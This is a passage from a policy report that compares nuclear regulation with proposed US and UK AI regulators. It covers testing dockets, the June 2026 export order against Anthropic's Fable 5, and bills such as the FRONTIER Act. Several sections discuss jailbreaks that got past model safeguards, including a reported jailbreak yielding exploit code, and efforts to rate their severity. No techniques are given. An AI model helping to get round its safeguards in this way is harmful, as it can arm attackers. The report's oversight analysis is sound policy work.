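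| Classified | Tests that use intelligence or knowledge of weapons | Everything except the fact that the tests took place and a general result |

On day 12, for example, testers find a prompt that makes the model write working attack code. The developer changes its safeguards on day 20, and the testers can no longer get the code. On day 30 the public reads that testers got past the safeguards once, that the developer says it has fixed the flaw, and that testers couldn't get past the safeguards when they tried again. The exact prompt is published in the summer. If the fix had failed and the developer had released the model anyway, the public would know that too.

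The docket should also make it hard to rewrite findings quietly. When the testers sign their report on day 26, CAISI could publish a hash of each section, which is a short code calculated from the text. Changing even one word would change the code, so a congressional committee with the full report could later check it against the published codes. This wouldn't stop an official from pressuring the testers before day 26, but the log of requests and the right to add a dissent would make that riskier.

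Developers would dislike the notice on day 1, because rivals and investors would learn from it that a new model was about a month away. That is a legitimate concern, and a government might reasonably withhold the model's name until release. Preparing redacted copies would also take staff time, and CAISI has very few staff.

Thirty days is too short for a hearing on each model. Outsiders could instead contest the test plan once a year, when CAISI would have to publish a draft, take comments and answer them in writing. A biologist who thought the plan missed an easy route to a dangerous virus could say so before a dozen models were tested under it.

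None of this would last if it were voluntary for CAISI, since the June instruction apparently took effect without any change in the law. Congress would have to require the docket by statute, as it did with the reactor committee's reports in 1957. *Trump v. Slaughter* would not prevent this, because a duty to publish does not limit whom the President can dismiss. The duty would also bind the next director. The classified row would be the hardest to enforce, because American judges rarely overrule a President on national security. The statute should therefore make officials justify each classified passage to a congressional committee, so that they can't classify a whole report because one page is dangerous.

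## Differences between nuclear power and AI that limit the transfer

The NRC gives a reactor's neighbours 60 days to request a hearing, but an AI regulator would have 30 days for its whole review. Some differences, like this one, only call for a faster version of a nuclear regulatory mechanism, while others make the mechanism nearly useless. Several also make independence both more necessary and harder to achieve.

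### How scholars use the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz sorts them into four groups: the early years of the technology, strategy between rival powers, international bodies and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last group is about regulators like the NRC, and her discussion of it cites just seven works. These works borrow a single outside overseer with deep expertise, a duty on developers to show that risks fall below a set threshold, incident reporting, and nuclear liability law. As Hatz summarizes them, they contain little about who appoints or funds the overseer or who can dismiss its head.

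The works Hatz reviewed often acknowledge that AI differs from nuclear technology in that it is software, changes quickly, is led by private companies, and has had no Hiroshima to make governments agree on the danger. Hatz thinks the comparison is still valuable because it has uses beyond supplying a template. In her view, scholars can use it to describe rivalry between states and to learn from failures such as the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The comparison also makes bold proposals easier to discuss. She considers it useful even to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

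This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but if a nuclear rule counts as a template when it suits AI and as a warning when it doesn't, the comparison can hardly fail. The same would be true of aviation or medicine. Hatz also included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so her sample leaves out people who considered the comparison and abandoned it. A government deciding whether to copy the NRC's funding or fixed terms needs to know whether those particular arrangements would work for AI.

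### No licence to refuse

Through licensing, the NRC knows which companies it regulates and can require them to hand over information. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, similarly argues that the Food and Drug Administration is strong because it controls a single point of entry, the marketing of a drug, whereas the points of entry to the AI market are haphazard. It is also unclear which companies are in that market, since counting every company that builds an AI system for its own use would include Walmart.

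If AI models don't need a licence, a regulator has no applications to open a docket on, no licence holders to charge, and no automatic right for its experts to examine a model. The other measures don't require licensing. A government can move a testing institute out of a ministry that promotes the industry, give its head a fixed term, or limit its staff's shareholdings, and Illinois will require private audits without licensing models. A body also faces less pressure if it can't refuse a product.

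But the lack of a licence is a legal choice, which a legislature could reverse. In the United States, something like a licence has begun to appear even though President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the programme is voluntary in name only.

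Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, came close to agreeing. He told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they don't follow the voluntary route, according to S&P Global (2026). Informal control of this kind can delay a product much as licensing can, but companies have no published criteria to meet and no clear way to appeal. Whoever exercises it needs at least as much independence as an NRC commissioner.

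### No agreed unit of danger

Nuclear regulators can quantify much of their work. An inspector can use radiation dose to compare a leaking valve with a hospital scan. Core-damage frequency is the estimated chance that a reactor's core will suffer serious damage in a given year, and the NRC's benchmark is one in 10,000. If all 95 American reactors only just met that benchmark, the country should expect about one damaged core a century.

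AI testers have no equivalent of the yearly accident probabilities that nuclear regulators use. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at a simulated attack. To turn that result into a yearly chance of serious harm, AISI and CAISI would need to know how many criminals would use the model, how well real networks would resist, and what the criminals could do without it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the AI industry has no agreed way to rate jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its current proposal would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would need to do, and how easily other people could find it. These criteria are sensible, but a regulator that adopted the scale as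 is would let the companies decide what counts as a serious failure of their own products.

AI has no measure comparable to radiation dose, and this weakens open records and private audits most. A nuclear docket shows whether a dose was over the limit, but a reader of an AI docket can't easily tell whether testers should have called a "moderate" jailbreak "severe". If a public body repeats a private audit and gets a different result, it may not know which to trust. Protections for decision-makers, such as location, tenure and funding, still work and matter more than in nuclear regulation, because an official who wants a softer finding may only need to change "severe" to "moderate".

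This difference is smaller if we compare AI with nuclear power in its early decades. The United States had already licensed dozens of reactors by 1975, when the first full study of accident odds estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary because reviewers had found that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. The agency didn't adopt numerical safety goals until 1986. Before then, regulators relied mainly on engineering judgment and wide safety margins, and an AI regulator could start the same way.

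Some nuclear limits also owed as much to diplomacy as to physics. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, disputes the common claim that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI lacks one. She writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disagreements about where that line was. Governments settled it through political, legal and technical negotiation, and adopted the controls they could agree on even where stricter ones were available. Her evidence concerns weapons, so it applies only loosely to reactor safety, but it suggests that AI regulators shouldn't wait for a scientific threshold that everyone accepts.

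### Models that change in months

Reactors run for decades, but a developer may replace its best model within months. Slow measures such as contested hearings, expert review of every product and long cooling-off periods therefore transfer least well. Private auditors can work faster. Fixed terms and multi-year budgets may be even more useful than in nuclear power, because the regulator needs people who remember what went wrong with earlier models.

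The speed of AI releases also makes interference easier. An official who wants to influence a reactor licence has to keep up the pressure through years of public letters and meetings. Holding back a report on an AI model for ten days may be enough, because by then the model is on sale.

However, an AI regulator would have the advantage of seeing many models and many small failures every year, rather than a few rare accidents, so its critics could find out fairly quickly whether its judgments were good.

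Reactor technology has sometimes changed quickly too. In the 1960s American utilities ordered reactors several times larger than any they had run, and regulators had to judge whether emergency cooling would work in cores of a size nobody had tested. The hearings of 1972 and 1973 were largely about this problem. However, each plant took years to build, and regulators could demand changes during that time, whereas an AI regulator might have only a month to do so.

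### What only the companies know

Nuclear expertise in the United States began inside government. Companies could not own reactors until 1954, and federal laboratories developed many of the early designs. AI expertise developed mostly outside government, and Hatz lists private industry's dominance of AI among the differences scholars raise most often.

Unlike in nuclear power, few people have learned outside the industry how to do the skilled work that AI oversight requires. This weakens public expert bodies, private auditors and staffing rules, which all depend on such people. A fixed term or a secure budget protects an AI institute's head as well as it does a nuclear regulator's, but it achieves less if only the developer can explain the test results. Independence from industry is therefore more necessary and harder to achieve than it was for the NRC.

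In one respect, AI companies have less of an advantage over outsiders than it seems. A reactor designer can use well-understood physics to calculate how hot a core will get, but an AI developer can't work out everything a model will do by inspecting its weights, so it has to test the model, as an outsider would. Anyone with a subscription can also try to break a released model, whereas the public can't test a reactor this way. Before release, and for models that a company uses only internally, outsiders see only what the company or the law allows.

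### Products that anyone can copy

A model that stays on its developer's servers is in some ways easier to control than a reactor. Anthropic switched off two models worldwide within hours in June 2026, while a reactor's fuel needs cooling for years after a shutdown.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and the developer loses control, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as machines with serial numbers that officials can track. Some of the scholars in Hatz's review would therefore control advanced chips, much as governments control enriched uranium, but they concede that releasing model weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

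*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) also argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes banning these models but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. This duty would have to apply mainly before a model is published, because developers can't fix copies they no longer control.

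The ease of copying AI models directly weakens only one safeguard of a regulator's independence, which is funding from industry fees. A fee on companies that sell models in the United States would raise nothing from a foreign developer that gives its weights away. Testers have more freedom with open models such as GLM-5.2, because they don't need permission to test them. But the other safeguards protect a decision that may come too late to matter. An independent regulator that found a serious danger in an open model after publication could warn people but couldn't recall the copies. Independence is therefore most needed before publication, because nearly all the pressure would fall on the decision made then.

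National nuclear regulators have also had to deal with the effects of other countries' mistakes, such as the fallout from Chernobyl that spread across Europe. But fallout becomes less concentrated with distance, while a copied AI model works just as well in another country.

### A government with three interests

The US government buys AI, promotes the companies that make it, and wants to stay ahead of China. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, notes that the government is a significant customer of many of the developers it has invited to join its voluntary reviews. An essay in Lawfare argues that two mistaken beliefs shape American policy. One is that the country gains by keeping its best models from rivals, and the other is that it can't risk regulating AI at home because China won't. The first could lead officials to restrict a fairly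 safe model, and the second could lead them to allow a dangerous one.

Early nuclear regulators worked for a state with the same three interests. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, competed with the Soviet Union, promoted civilian reactors and licensed them. Röhrlich describes Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal as partly an effort to win acceptance for nuclear technology despite its risks and to shape the new world order. American AI oversight in 2026 therefore looks much more like the early Commission than like the NRC.

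Congress could separate safety from promotion in 1974 partly because a power station and a bomb are different objects. It made the NRC responsible for regulating civilian reactors and left weapons with other agencies. Civilian and military AI are harder to separate because the same model can serve both purposes. A model that helps a bank find and fix flaws in its software can also help a spy find flaws to exploit, so the military and the intelligence agencies will always claim an interest in the civilian product.

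The government's mixed interests in AI make a regulator's independence from government much more important than it is in nuclear power. They also weaken some of the usual safeguards. The choice of which department houses the regulator is weakened most, because few departments are neutral. Open records are weakened because officials can often claim that secrecy protects national security, and tenure is weakened because a President who can't remove a regulator can act through another department. Fee formulas, private audits and rules about shareholdings are less affected.

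### The June 2026 export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners who defend computer networks. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter ordering that access by foreign users require an export licence. Anthropic withdrew both models entirely because it couldn't check its users' nationality. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

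According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that a jailbreak could turn Fable into a working "cyber weapon". On this account, the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

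Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had found a few minor, already known flaws. After more testing, it acknowledged that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, which its first statement had not mentioned. It added that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese company's Kimi K2.7.

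This result favors Anthropic, but others could check this specific claim by running the same prompts, and the government published no evidence against it. If it is right, the order did little to keep this particular ability from attackers. The government could still argue that a jailbreak that worked once on such a powerful model might lead to worse ones.

The legal basis was also doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. It is unclear whether a company "exports" a model by answering a foreigner's question, since the weights never leave its servers. At least one lawsuit challenged the order on 23 June.

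Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then the company had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests.

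CAISI's role is the least clear. Asked whether the export control bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler told the House committee that assessing risk was CAISI's job. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have warned Lutnick about a danger that it later considered fixed, disagreed with the order from the start, or not been asked until afterwards. Because no assessment is public, outsiders can't tell whether a politician followed or ignored the government's own testers.

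### What an independent regulator would have changed

An independent regulator might have acted against Fable too. A report of a jailbreak in a very capable new model is a reasonable cause for concern, and a cautious regulator could have suspended the model while it ran tests. But it would probably have had to explain itself. When the NRC orders a plant to shut down immediately, it must give its reasons, and the owner can demand a hearing. In a similar order to Anthropic, the regulator would have stated what the testers found and which rule the company had broken.

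The regulator would also have had to explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could stay on sale if that model could find the same flaws. It could have compared the models before or soon after the order, since running the same prompts on several models should take days at most. The comparison matters because the Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order. A regulator outside that dispute would have been more credible, though none of this proves that Lutnick acted out of spite.

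There was no agreed scale for rating jailbreaks, so even an honest, independent regulator would have had to guess how serious this one was, and Anthropic could have disputed the guess. A published standard would have helped whoever applied it, including Lutnick.

An American regulator might also have been left out. The order used export law, which Commerce could still use if Congress created an AI regulator, and Kessler said such letters don't need formal approval from other departments. Congress could bar Commerce from withdrawing a model on safety grounds without a published finding from the regulator, perhaps with an exception for the first few days of an emergency. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President could probably still dismiss regulators who refused to make the finding, but the public would see the dismissals.

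Nearly everyone in this dispute thinks the government should have some power to stop a model. Anthropic wants it to have that power under a fair and open process set by law. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Wilf-Townsend wants private auditors to do the routine testing but thinks it would be unwise for the government to hand over national security reviews.

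### The differences set against the levers

| Difference | Levers it weakens | Levers it mostly leaves alone | Does it make independence more needed? | How different was nuclear power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | Funding, public experts, open records | Location, tenure, private auditors, staffing rules | Less while the body can block nothing; more once an informal gate exists | Different by law, which a legislature can change |
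| No agreed measure of risk | Private auditors, open records | Location, tenure, funding, public experts, staffing rules | Yes, because findings depend on judgment | Similar until the 1970s |
| Models change in months | Public experts, staffing rules, open records | Location, tenure, funding, private auditors | Yes, because a short delay can decide a case | Different in degree |
| Companies hold most of the knowledge | Public experts, private auditors, staffing rules | Location, tenure, funding, open records | Yes, from industry | Nearly the reverse, since government had the early expertise |
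| Anyone can copy open weights | Funding | The other six, though they protect a weaker power | Yes before publication; much less after | Different in kind |
| Government is customer, promoter and rival | Location, tenure, open records | Funding, public experts, private auditors, staffing rules | Yes, from government | Similar in the 1950s, but easier to separate later |

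## Proposals for an AI regulator, tested against the nuclear design

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for an AI law that would create an independent regulator much like the NRC. The regulator would license companies developing the most advanced general-purpose models. To get a licence, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report failures. The regulator could audit applicants and would keep a public database of serious incidents. Its staff would follow strong conflict-of-interest rules.

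Parts of the industry wanted something similar. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate panel chaired by Blumenthal for a new agency that could license powerful models and revoke those licences. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licensing at a hearing on the framework that September. Skeptics suspected that big companies liked licences because small rivals would struggle to get them.

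The framework called the body independent but did not explain who would appoint its leaders or pay for it. The two senators' 2025 bill put mandatory testing inside the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department has weapons scientists and some of the world's fastest computers, but it also promotes nuclear power and has regained influence over the NRC. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill a year later.

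The three leading bills of late 2026 would all put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI. They would give the government much more power over developers than it has now, but would do little to protect the officials who would use that power.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft would have given CAISI a basis in law, a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary and $100 million a year, about nine times its present budget, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Trahan's office. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

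In July the two sponsors introduced the part about advanced models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), and asks more of the bigger ones:

- All of them must publish a report with each new model and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
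- Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and hire a yearly auditor to check that they follow the framework.
- Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed IVO, which judges whether their protections are good enough.

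A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the IVOs. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this person without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. The bill sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal. An under secretary appointed by a department head would probably count as an inferior officer, and Congress may still be able to protect inferior officers from dismissal. The bill could therefore have included that protection, though a court might well have rejected it for an official who writes binding rules.

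The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds that determine which companies and models the law covers, but could not lower them. An Under Secretary who wanted to please developers could therefore exempt some of them by regulation, while a stricter successor might struggle to extend the law to new kinds of dangerous models.

The Secretary would have the power to issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's training, release or internal use, after consulting the Under Secretary. The Secretary issued the export order against Anthropic in June 2026 and would now have clearer legal power to take similar action.

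### What the auditors would decide

IVOs would have to judge whether a company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that the model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

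That standard addresses the complaint that safety regulators ignore the benefits of what they regulate, but it may be very lenient. Suppose an auditor expects a model to produce $20 billion in benefits and thinks it could help someone carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people. American agencies often value a prevented death at roughly $13 million, so the attack would cost about $130 billion. The auditor would have to think the attack more than 15 percent likely before the risk outweighed the benefits. Most people would want the government to act at a much lower probability.

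The standard also wrongly makes auditors, who would be hired by the developer, responsible for deciding how much danger to accept as well as measuring it. Private verification is easiest to defend when the private body only measures the danger and elected officials decide how much to accept.

The bill has some good rules to keep IVOs honest. IVOs must disclose their funding and show that they're independent of the AI industry. They must send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before the government sees it. They must also describe any limits the developer placed on their access. An IVO loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protections, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Expert panels on particular dangers would advise the Under Secretary on whom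 to license.

However, the developer would choose its IVO, as plants in Gujarat once chose their pollution auditors, and disasters are so rare that a lenient IVO might work for years before anyone proved it wrong. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the GAO would report every year on whether the auditors were staying independent of the industry. This is one of the bill's best features, because the GAO works for Congress and the President can't simply dismiss its head. But the review doesn't cover the officials who receive the auditors' reports, and a President who wanted a finding ignored would put pressure on those officials.

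The detailed conflict-of-interest rules also apply to the auditors. The Under Secretary's staff would follow ordinary federal ethics laws, with no equivalent of the NRC's list of forbidden shareholdings.

### What the public would see

Developers would write most of the public record, and no official would have to explain in public why a particular model was safe enough. Developers could remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they explained why, kept the original for five years and sent the Under Secretary a full copy. The July text contradicts itself on the yearly compliance audit, since it requires developers to send the Under Secretary a full copy but also gives the Under Secretary access only to a redacted one. The government would publish a list of registered developers, and from 2028 the Under Secretary would send Congress a yearly anonymized summary of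 incidents.

The exemption from freedom-of-information law would make this worse. There is a good case for withholding passages that describe unfixed flaws. But the current law already has exceptions for trade secrets and classified material, and a lawsuit under that law showed that officials had withheld every page of the White House's testing framework. A narrower exemption could protect technical details while keeping the public's right to request letters between officials and companies.

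### The later bills

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two stronger bills have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. The revised FRONTIER Act still relies on IVOs and has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. Of the three, it is the closest to nuclear licensing because no advanced model could go on sale without government approval. IVOs would test the models. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

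The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators there instead. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline in November and a draft soon afterwards. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could also limit how quickly a company's models gain new abilities, and require people to stay in charge of AI research. Jacobs said the bill would add civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

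Evaluators who work inside a company would see problems that never reach a formal report, but they would need a rotation rule, as the NRC's resident inspectors do. Placing five evaluators at each of six companies would cost CAISI about $15 million a year, more than its whole budget, if each worked 1,500 hours at the NRC's hourly rate of $337.

Hashim and colleagues worry mainly that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. They compare what the three regulators could do to companies, but not how the regulators' heads would keep their jobs or get funding. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President could probably dismiss the heads at will, whatever the bills say about tenure.

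### A lax President and a vindictive one

Suppose that three weeks before a model's launch, testers find it could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. The President is close to the company and wants the launch to go ahead. Under the FRONTIER Act, the President would only need the Commerce Secretary to do nothing. Under the SAFE AI Act, the company would have to break a published standard to launch, but it might reasonably expect the department not to punish it. The MONITOR Act would give the most protection, because an official would have to sign an approval. If that official refused, the President would have to find a replacement, which people would notice.

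Now suppose the model is safe but the President dislikes the company. Under the FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts, the Secretary would have to issue an order, which the company could challenge in court. Under the MONITOR Act, officials could delay approval for a very long time. Licensing therefore gives companies the least protection from a vindictive President, even though it best protects the public from a lax one. The NRC addresses this problem by publishing its standards and the reasons for its decisions, and an AI licensing law would need to require both.

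State governments could provide another check. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and sue developers that break the rules. In its answers about the June draft, Trahan's office said that sharing enforcement with the states keeps the federal government from being a "single point of failure". The President can't dismiss a state attorney general, so state enforcement is one of the stronger protections in the bills.

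But the same July text would have stopped states from passing some new AI laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called this controversial in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. ARI also objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By December, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws.

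### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could stop a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence.

Safety advocates disliked Anthropic's bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), whose headline refers to a figure of 50 people, reported that other critics said the bill let tech companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. This objection is weaker than Hashim's because the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 also define a catastrophe as harm to more than 50 people.

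Anthropic responded to a different complaint, that the draft would override state laws. The company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, The Next Web reported.

The draft has one advantage over the other bills, which is that the final decision would belong to a federal judge, who has the job for life and whom the President can't dismiss. If it had been law in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to show a judge the evidence against Fable 5. Anthropic had its own reasons to want this rule. It would also work badly for safety, because the government would have to prove that a danger was imminent, and the best time to act is usually earlier. A better rule would let the government suspend a model for a week or two on reasonable evidence, then require the government to persuade a judge to extend the suspension.

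### Designs outside the Commerce Department

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and others announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A new department would not have to promote AI companies, which would solve the problem of where to put the regulator. But its head would sit in the President's Cabinet, so it would be no more independent of the White House than Commerce is.

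ControlAI, a campaign group that also wants to prohibit superintelligence, has proposed a licensing regulator with an independent board. In the United States, the President could probably fire the board's members.

Britain could protect such a board by law, but its government has not introduced a bill to create an AI regulator. Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced a bill in 2023 and again in 2025 to create an AI Authority. The authority would coordinate existing regulators and accredit private auditors but would not license models. A minister would set it up by regulations and could abolish it the same way after consulting whomever the minister thought appropriate, so it would have little independence.

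The Office for Nuclear Regulation is a better British model, and Parliament could copy most of its design for AI. It became a separate legal body in 2014, funded mostly by charges on nuclear sites. The government placed it under the Department for Work and Pensions, which had no role in promoting nuclear power, and the law generally bars ministers from telling it how to decide a particular case.

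| Proposal | Who decides | Who can remove them | Who tests | Can it block a model? | Other protections or gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, for comparison | Five commissioners | The President, probably at will since *Slaughter* | NRC staff and a safety committee | Yes, by refusing a licence | Industry fees, a public docket and rules on shareholdings |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | An independent body | Not specified | The body audits applicants | Yes, by refusing a licence | Staff conflict rules and a public database |
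| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Commerce Secretary and an Under Secretary | The President | Licensed IVOs | Yes, in an emergency | Yearly GAO review of auditors; fees pay only for the register; exempt from freedom-of-information law |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A Commerce regulator | The President | IVOs | Yes | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | A Commerce regulator | The President | IVOs | Yes, by withholding approval | Stronger state laws survive |
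| SAFE AI Act draft | The Commerce Secretary and CAISI | The President | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Stronger state laws survive |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | Congress, by impeachment | Evaluators without a licence | Only if the risk is imminent | Would override some state laws |
| Holmes's bill (UK) | An AI Authority | A minister could abolish it | Accredited private auditors | No | Set up by ministerial regulations |

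### Why Commerce?

The Obernolte and Trahan draft chose Commerce nearly four weeks before the *Slaughter* ruling of 29 June 2026, and the idea was older still. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a bill from the Congress that ended in January 2025, would have put an AI Safety Review Office there. The ruling may have discouraged later drafters from looking elsewhere, because Congress has less to gain from creating a separate agency if the President can dismiss the head of any regulator.

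A more likely reason is that Commerce already has staff at CAISI who test models. That is a good argument for the SAFE AI Act, which would use CAISI, but a weak one for the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which never mentions CAISI and gives the work to a new office.

Committee jurisdiction probably influenced the bill's design too. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of the legislation on technology. Their bill went there first, with other committees sharing it. Sponsors often prefer a design that keeps a bill in front of colleagues they know. But the same committee oversees the NRC and the Federal Trade Commission, so its members could have written a bill for a separate agency without giving up control of it.

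The strongest argument for starting an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department is speed. A new agency needs offices, lawyers and a payroll before it can inspect anything, and AI models improve every few months. Congress could reasonably start in Commerce and move the regulator later, as it separated nuclear safety from promotion twenty years after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The danger is that the temporary arrangement will last twenty years too. Departments rarely give up power voluntarily, and by then companies may have grown used to dealing with officials who also want them to succeed.

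The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have been slow to put into practice, because it barely sets up its own office. The Under Secretary's post appears in one line of the definitions. The bill has no section establishing an office, no budget and no special power to hire technical experts, all of which the June draft had given CAISI. The only fee the Under Secretary could charge developers is for the cost of running the register. Yet within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to write the rules for safety frameworks and for licensing IVOs, define which changes to a model count as substantial, and set up a confidential system for reporting incidents. A new official without staff would probably have to borrow people from CAISI or rely on drafts from the industry.

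Safety groups have concentrated on other problems. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other organisations asked for safety standards set by government rather than companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They called these the minimum they would accept. These measures would make a regulator more independent of AI companies, but the list does not cover how the regulator's head is appointed or dismissed, or whether the regulator should be in a department that promotes the industry.

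Sponsors could fix several of these problems while keeping the office in the Commerce Department. They could require the Senate to confirm the Under Secretary, give the office its own budget, ban its staff from owning shares in AI developers, and have the GAO check each year whether officials had changed or ignored an auditor's findings. These changes would take a few pages of text, and none of them depends on the removal protection that the Supreme Court has struck down.
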